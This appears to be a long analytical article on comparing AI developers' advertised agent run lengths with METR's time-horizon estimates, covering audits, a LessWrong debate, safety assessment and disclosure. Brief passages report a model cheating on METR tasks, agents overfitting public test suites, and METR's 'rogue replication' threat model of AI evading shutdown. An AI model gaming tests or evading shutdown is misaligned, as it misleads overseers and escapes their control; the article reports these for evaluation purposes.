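The individual pieces of work were much shorter than the projects. Carlini's 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if the agents never paused. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, apart from the notes and code they had saved. If the August Fermat team had 50 agents, they spent an average of about 26 minutes of agent time on each theorem. Some theorems must have taken far longer, and planning how they fit together was also a long task. But dividing the work into short pieces explains how a model with a horizon of about 12 hours could help build something that would take a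 person many months.

The repeat of the Fermat proof was about nine times as fast as the August run, but it had many times more agents, a newer model and a head start. The two times therefore don't show how much the newer model contributed to the speedup.

Part of a run's clock time can also be wasted. Carlini found that Claude "can't tell time" and would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only a small sample of them. Sumner's agents sometimes stalled for minutes because he had forgotten to pay for a faster disk.

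### How to audit a published run

An outsider should start by building the program from a fresh copy of the code, on a machine that the developer didn't set up. This test takes the least effort, and Cursor's browser reportedly failed it at first. Outsiders should also note which version they tested, because developers often repair a project after announcing it. Building isn't always easy, though, and the August Fermat proof takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory.

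The next step is to run tests that the agents never saw. For a compiler, an auditor could collect 100 ordinary C programs that aren't in any of the public test suites. If all 100 work, the failure rate on such programs is probably below 3%. If 20 fail even though the compiler passes 99% of the public tests, the agents have mostly learned to pass those tests. Users also compile programs that the agents never saw, so the list of reported bugs is also worth checking.

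Finding reused work takes more skill. An auditor can check any claim that agents wrote everything against the list of libraries the program depends on, which is usually public. A program can also rely on other software while it runs. Removing GCC from the computer, for example, would quickly show which parts of Claude's compiler depended on it. Code that a model reproduces from its training data is harder to detect because it may be in a different programming language from the original. Judging it takes an expert like Lattner who knows the older programs well.

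The human role is the hardest part to check from outside. A project's history shows when the code changed, but usually not what a person typed to the agents, who wrote the tests or how often the team started again. An auditor should ask for the instructions, a log of human messages and an account of the abandoned attempts. Sumner volunteers much of this information in the article, including the three hours of preparation and the false starts. Truell's statement that nobody intervened for a week provides very little of it, since the engineers could have done most of their work before the week began.

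## How should the two kinds of figure for one model be weighed?

Most readers will never audit a published run, and have only the developer's run length and sometimes a time horizon from METR. The table gives both figures for models from 2025 and 2026, with METR's 95% confidence interval for two of the longest horizons. The shorter horizons are also uncertain, by roughly a factor of two. Suite 1.0 is METR's original set of tasks, suite 1.1 is the enlarged set from January 2026, and TH2 is the set of much longer tasks from November.

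| Model | Advertised run | METR's 50% horizon | Suite | Run ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Nearly 7 h, at Rakuten | 1 h 20 min | 1.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 2 h 17 min | 1.0 | – |
| GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) | More than 7 h | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 30 h | 1 h 53 min | 1.0 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | More than 24 h | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 1.0 | 9 |
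| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 weeks, with 16 agents | About 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) | 1.1 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | About a working week | TH2 | – |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex have separate rows because they are different models. OpenAI gave a run length of seven hours for GPT-5-Codex, while the results log on METR's website lists only GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Dividing the first figure by the second would not compare a claim with a test of the same model.

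The 2025 rows are out of date. According to Faisal, by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks of about a working week, roughly 20 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, though the comparison is loose because the test suites differ. The two kinds of figure are also harder to pair for the newest models. Anthropic advertises "days" of work for Claude Fable 5.2, which has no published horizon. GPT-6 Astra has a horizon, but OpenAI's release page gives no run length for it.

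### Why dividing one figure by the other doesn't work

Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 16 does not show that Anthropic exaggerated sixteenfold, because an honest developer's ratio need not be one. A model that works four times as fast as a person would finish a two-hour task in half an hour. If its horizon were two hours and its developer advertised that run, the ratio would be a quarter, even though the developer had not understated what the model can do.

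Even for a single project, the ratio also depends on what the developer decides to count. Anthropic's C compiler took two weeks, or 28 times Opus 4.6's horizon. Adding up the hours of all 16 agents would raise the ratio to about 450. The average session lasted less than three hours, under a quarter of the horizon.

The two numbers are also different kinds of statistic, since the developer's is a record and METR's is an estimate from all its runs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval around METR's estimate alone allows the ratio of the developer's figure to METR's to be anywhere from 4 to 19.

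Before METR had tested Sonnet 4.5, a LessWrong commenter jokingly suggested using the ratio as a conversion rate. Dividing the model's advertised 30 hours by a little less than seven would give a horizon of more than four hours. Opus 4's actual ratio, 5.25, would have given 5 hours 43 minutes, but METR's estimate was a third of that. Applying Sonnet 4.5's ratio to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an underestimate, an hour and a half, when METR found 2 hours 42 minutes. The advertised runs also put these two models in the wrong order, since Sonnet 4.5 has the longer run but the shorter horizon.

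A steady ratio would still be hard to interpret, because Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor raises difficulty much more at some lengths than at others.

### The argument over Claude Sonnet 4.5

The joke came from a discussion that covered most of the positions people still take on these claims. It began in *t14n's shortform*, where a pseudonymous LessWrong user posted the 30-hour claim next to METR's trend and asked how others interpreted it. One commenter replied that if the claim was even close to true, it would completely change their view of AI progress, but that they would "update towards not believing Anthropic about this stuff" if the task length turned out to be about four hours. METR's estimate, a day after the release, was less than half that.

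Another commenter objected that this test of Anthropic's honesty rested on a misunderstanding of METR's task lengths, which measure something closer to the complexity of a problem. A model might be able to work indefinitely without losing coherence and still have a horizon of ten minutes, because the horizon depends on both coherence and intelligence, and a model can have much more of one than the other.

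In reply, the commenter accepted the distinction but called the claim "still a little misleading" for a model that could only do two-hour tasks, arguing that most people can only make sense of "30 hours of work" by imagining a person doing it. The commenter added that even GPT-4 could stay coherent for 30 hours if run slowly enough, and asked what the number then meant.

The second commenter was right that the two figures don't conflict. A two-hour horizon isn't evidence that the 30-hour run never happened or that the chat app didn't work, so it can't show that Anthropic lied. Better grounds for distrust would be a log showing that the agent was stuck for most of the run, or evidence that 49 similar runs had failed.

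But the complaint that the claim misleads people is also right. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We are on an exponential curve* treated the 30 hours as a new value for the task duration that METR estimates. A commenter advised waiting for METR's own evaluation, since the figure came from "claims of continued effort" and not from success on carefully measured tasks. Tom's Guide made a similar mistake when it compared the figure with a full work week. Anthropic could have prevented this with one sentence explaining that it was reporting clock time.

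The GPT-4 example shows that clock time is a poor measure of coherence, but it doesn't show that the 30 hours were meaningless. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writing continuously for 30 hours would produce 5.4 million tokens. A slowed-down GPT-4 could take just as long to write a few thousand. Keeping track of a project is much harder over millions of tokens than over a few thousand. Anthropic could have answered the objection by publishing the number of tokens or steps.

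t14n defended Anthropic on the grounds that the company was displaying a customer's testimonial and probably didn't mean that the model consistently completed tasks of tens of hours. The second part is plausible. The first is only partly true, because Anthropic also reported more than 30 hours in its own voice higher up the page.

After METR's result, another commenter conceded that Anthropic had never claimed 30 hours of human-equivalent work, but said the episode had further lowered their trust in its publicity. This is a fairer criticism than the original one. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but it was a poor guide to what the model could do, and readers had reason to expect a company that knew METR's work to explain how the two measures differed.

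### Which figure answers which question

The developer's figure deserves the most weight when the question is whether a model can keep going. METR doesn't publish how long its agents run, and one well-documented run is enough to show that a long run is possible. Independent tests can still indicate whether the extra time helped. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as able to work across millions of tokens on a single task, and it evidently could. But when METR allowed it up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then, tokens beyond the first five million made only a modest difference. Many of METR's tasks are too short to need more, so the result might differ on a big project.

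Someone who wants to know whether the model will finish a particular job should start by comparing the 80% horizon with the time a capable newcomer would need for that job, and should give almost no weight to a run length reported without a success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, with an interval of 9 to 80 minutes. A team that gave it an eight-hour job because it had once run for 24 hours would have chosen a task 16 times as long as that horizon.

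Even the horizon should be adjusted downward if the job has no automatic check or involves other people. METR wrote in the same evaluation that agents could solve many hard programming tasks of about an hour while making "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party". A trial on ten of the company's own jobs would be better evidence than either published figure. But ten successes in a row wouldn't guarantee reliability, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would complete all ten jobs in about one of every 18 such trials.

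Judging whether a model is better than the last one requires running the same test on both. OpenAI's advertised run lengths more than tripled in about two months, from seven hours for GPT-5-Codex to 24 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was only 18% longer than GPT-5's, and the 80% horizon rose from 26 minutes to about 30. METR described the change as a mild improvement. GPT-5 isn't quite the right predecessor for this comparison, but the horizons are still a much better guide to improvement than the advertised run lengths.

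Because METR gave both models the same tasks, an 18% difference between their horizons may be detectable even though the interval runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to nearly six hours. When METR removed seven tasks that seemed faulty, both horizons rose by about 28% and the comparison barely changed. This applies only to horizons from the same suite, because comparing a TH2 result with one from suite 1.0 partly measures the change of tasks.

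A safety assessor reads the figures almost the opposite way, because they have to consider the worst that could happen, including with models the developer hasn't finished. So even a result that is the best of fifty runs is important evidence.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how an assessor can use a horizon. METR assessed two dangers, AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to operate independently of people and evade shutdown. It assumed that OpenAI would progress at the fastest plausible rate and might already have had similar models internally for some time, which gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, partly because agents usually do worse in the real world than on benchmarks.

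Anthropic's models soon came close to these limits, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16. The projection covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend, so these results don't refute it. But they suggest that a safety case based on a time horizon should expire quickly and shouldn't be applied to another company's models.

A horizon also doesn't measure whether a model would misuse its abilities. METR's low-risk conclusion relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about training and security, which METR said it had not verified. A question this serious needs a broader assessment, such as the one METR made of Anthropic a year later, with the horizon as one input.

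### When the independent figure is missing or weak

Many models never get a measured time horizon, but readers can estimate one roughly from the trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon fell between the predictions of METR's seven-month and four-month doubling times. But according to Cotra, the long-run trend implied that the best horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Such an estimate is probably good enough for choosing which models to try, but not for planning a project.

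For Claude Fable 5.2, for example, a reader has Anthropic's claim of "days" but no time horizon to compare it with. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with Fable 5.2, was favourable about work that a program can check, but Fable 5.2 fell short in Hong's test on Epoch AI's own work. These results give some reason to try Fable 5.2 on a long job with good tests. They also give a reason not to leave it alone for days on an ambiguous job, the use that Anthropic's product page advertises.

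Sometimes METR has tested the model but the suite is too easy. METR estimated when suite 1.0 would become too easy by imagining an agent that matched the best real result on each task. This agent's time horizon was only about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. An estimate near that range mostly shows that the model has passed nearly every task. A cautious buyer should plan with the lower end of the estimate's interval, and a safety assessor with the upper end. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

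Public projects deserve more weight than usual when the test is saturated. Cotra pointed to agents that had written a browser and a C compiler or ported a giant game, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. Developers chose to publicise these jobs, which were unusually well specified, so the results raise the estimate for similar work but are little evidence about other kinds of work.

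A developer may also reasonably object that the evaluator's scaffold held its model back, but in the best-documented case this was wrong. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and estimated a 50% horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. The comparison was preliminary because METR couldn't run exactly the same tasks in each scaffold. METR also suspected that Codex was built for somewhat different ways of working, and Codex may well be better when an engineer is present to answer questions.

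In other cases the developer's scaffold is clearly stronger. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem failed until Anthropic's team moved them to Prove2Me. A customer who can use the same scaffold should give the developer's result its full weight, and one who can't should mostly ignore it. A safety assessor should assume that somebody else will eventually build an equally good scaffold. METR sensibly asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically, though the answer depends on the company's word.

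### Reading a claim about GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a useful model to practise on because it has both an endurance claim from an early tester and independent results. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but METR's November time horizon is for GPT-6 Astra. The endurance claim comes from the newsletter Latent Space, whose *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, reports that the model can "keep coherence over billions of tokens of a single agent thread". Latent Space had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens in all.

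Token counts can be as misleading as hours. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need 116 days to write a billion tokens, almost certainly longer than the writers had the model. Most of the total must therefore be text that Astra read or that other agents wrote. An agent normally re-reads its history at every step, so with 500,000 tokens of history it would pass a billion tokens after 2,000 steps. If it wrote 500 tokens at each step, the writing would take less than three hours at the same speed.

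Price is another clue to how long the thread lasted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for text the model has recently processed. A billion tokens would cost at least $1,000 even if every one qualified for the discount. The newsletter's headline describes Astra as an engineer for less than $6 an hour. If that rate is for clock time, $1,000 would pay for about a week. So the thread could have lasted anywhere from a few hours to a week or more.

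The total of 20 billion tokens also limits how many such threads there could have been. If "billions" means at least two, the writers had enough tokens for at most ten threads of that size, even if they did nothing else. That is too few to infer a success rate, and a thread can stay coherent without finishing the job. The claim is decent evidence that Astra can keep going for a very long time. It comes from people who used the model heavily, but OpenAI had chosen them for early access.

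METR's result is the one to use for judging whether Astra would finish a particular job. If the usual ratio holds, a 50% horizon of about 40 hours probably means an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. A company could reasonably give Astra a job that would take a new contractor a day, if tests can check the result and somebody reviews it. The case for giving it work that depends on judgement is much weaker, because models did poorly on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's office work.

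How Astra compares with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the kind of work. Astra scored 67 on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, at about the same cost and with a third of the tokens. The two models tied at 61 on the same company's general intelligence index. Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, up from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on software.

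Astra therefore looks somewhat better than its predecessor at coding and much more efficient. That makes "billions of tokens" an odd reason to admire a model, since one that can do the same job with a third of the tokens is better. OpenAI's own release page supports this reading, because Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at operating a computer and took about half the time.

The claim alone doesn't show whether Astra is dangerous, but it is a reason to look further. Latent Space also reports that Astra can command other agents and deploy entire systems, and a model doing this over a very long thread has many chances to cause harm while nobody is watching. OpenAI found that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in one test, which is reassuring, but only about that test. A company planning long unattended runs should limit what the agent can access and decide in advance who will respond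 to an alert.

A sensible buyer would give Astra a checkable job of about a day, with a spending limit, and repeat it several times. The billions of tokens hardly affect that decision.

### What developers should disclose

Readers could skip most of this investigation if developers published a few more facts with each claim. The last column of the table is an invented example.

| Item | What to publish | Example |
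|---|---|---|
| Task | The full instructions and starting files | Replace the payment system of an online shop |
| Human time | How long people took, and how well they knew the code | 30 hours, from three engineers new to the code |
| Attempts | Every run started, including abandoned ones | 20 |
| Success rate | The number that succeeded, and who or what decided | 12 passed hidden tests and a maintainer's review |
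| Interventions | Corrections, answers, approvals and restarts | None in 17 runs, one in each of the other three |
| Cost | The average per attempt and per success | $900 and $1,500 |
| Output | The code and a timed log, for failures too | All 20 runs |

A developer could then add the run length, preferably the median as well as the longest. Clock time would be useful alongside the other information, because a reader could see what the model had achieved in that time.

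The claim would be comparable with METR's figures if the developer also reported how long the job takes a person and how often the model succeeds. For example, on METR's curve, 12 successes in 20 attempts at a 30-hour job imply a 50% horizon of about 45 hours for jobs of that kind. With only 20 attempts, chance alone would allow anything from about 17 to 125 hours. The figure would probably also overstate the model's ability, because the developer would have chosen the job, but it would still give readers a meaningful estimate to debate.

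The developer's definition of success matters nearly as much as the count. METR's horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes if METR had counted runs in which the model cheated as successes. A developer that relies on automatic tests alone could inflate its success rate in the same way without noticing.

Companies already publish parts of this, as OpenAI did for Astra's computer use and Anthropic did for one of Opus 5.5's jobs. Nobody will repeat a $165,000 project like Bun's translation 20 times for a launch page, but its developer can still state that it ran once, list the false starts and corrections, and publish the code. Bun's creator did most of these things.
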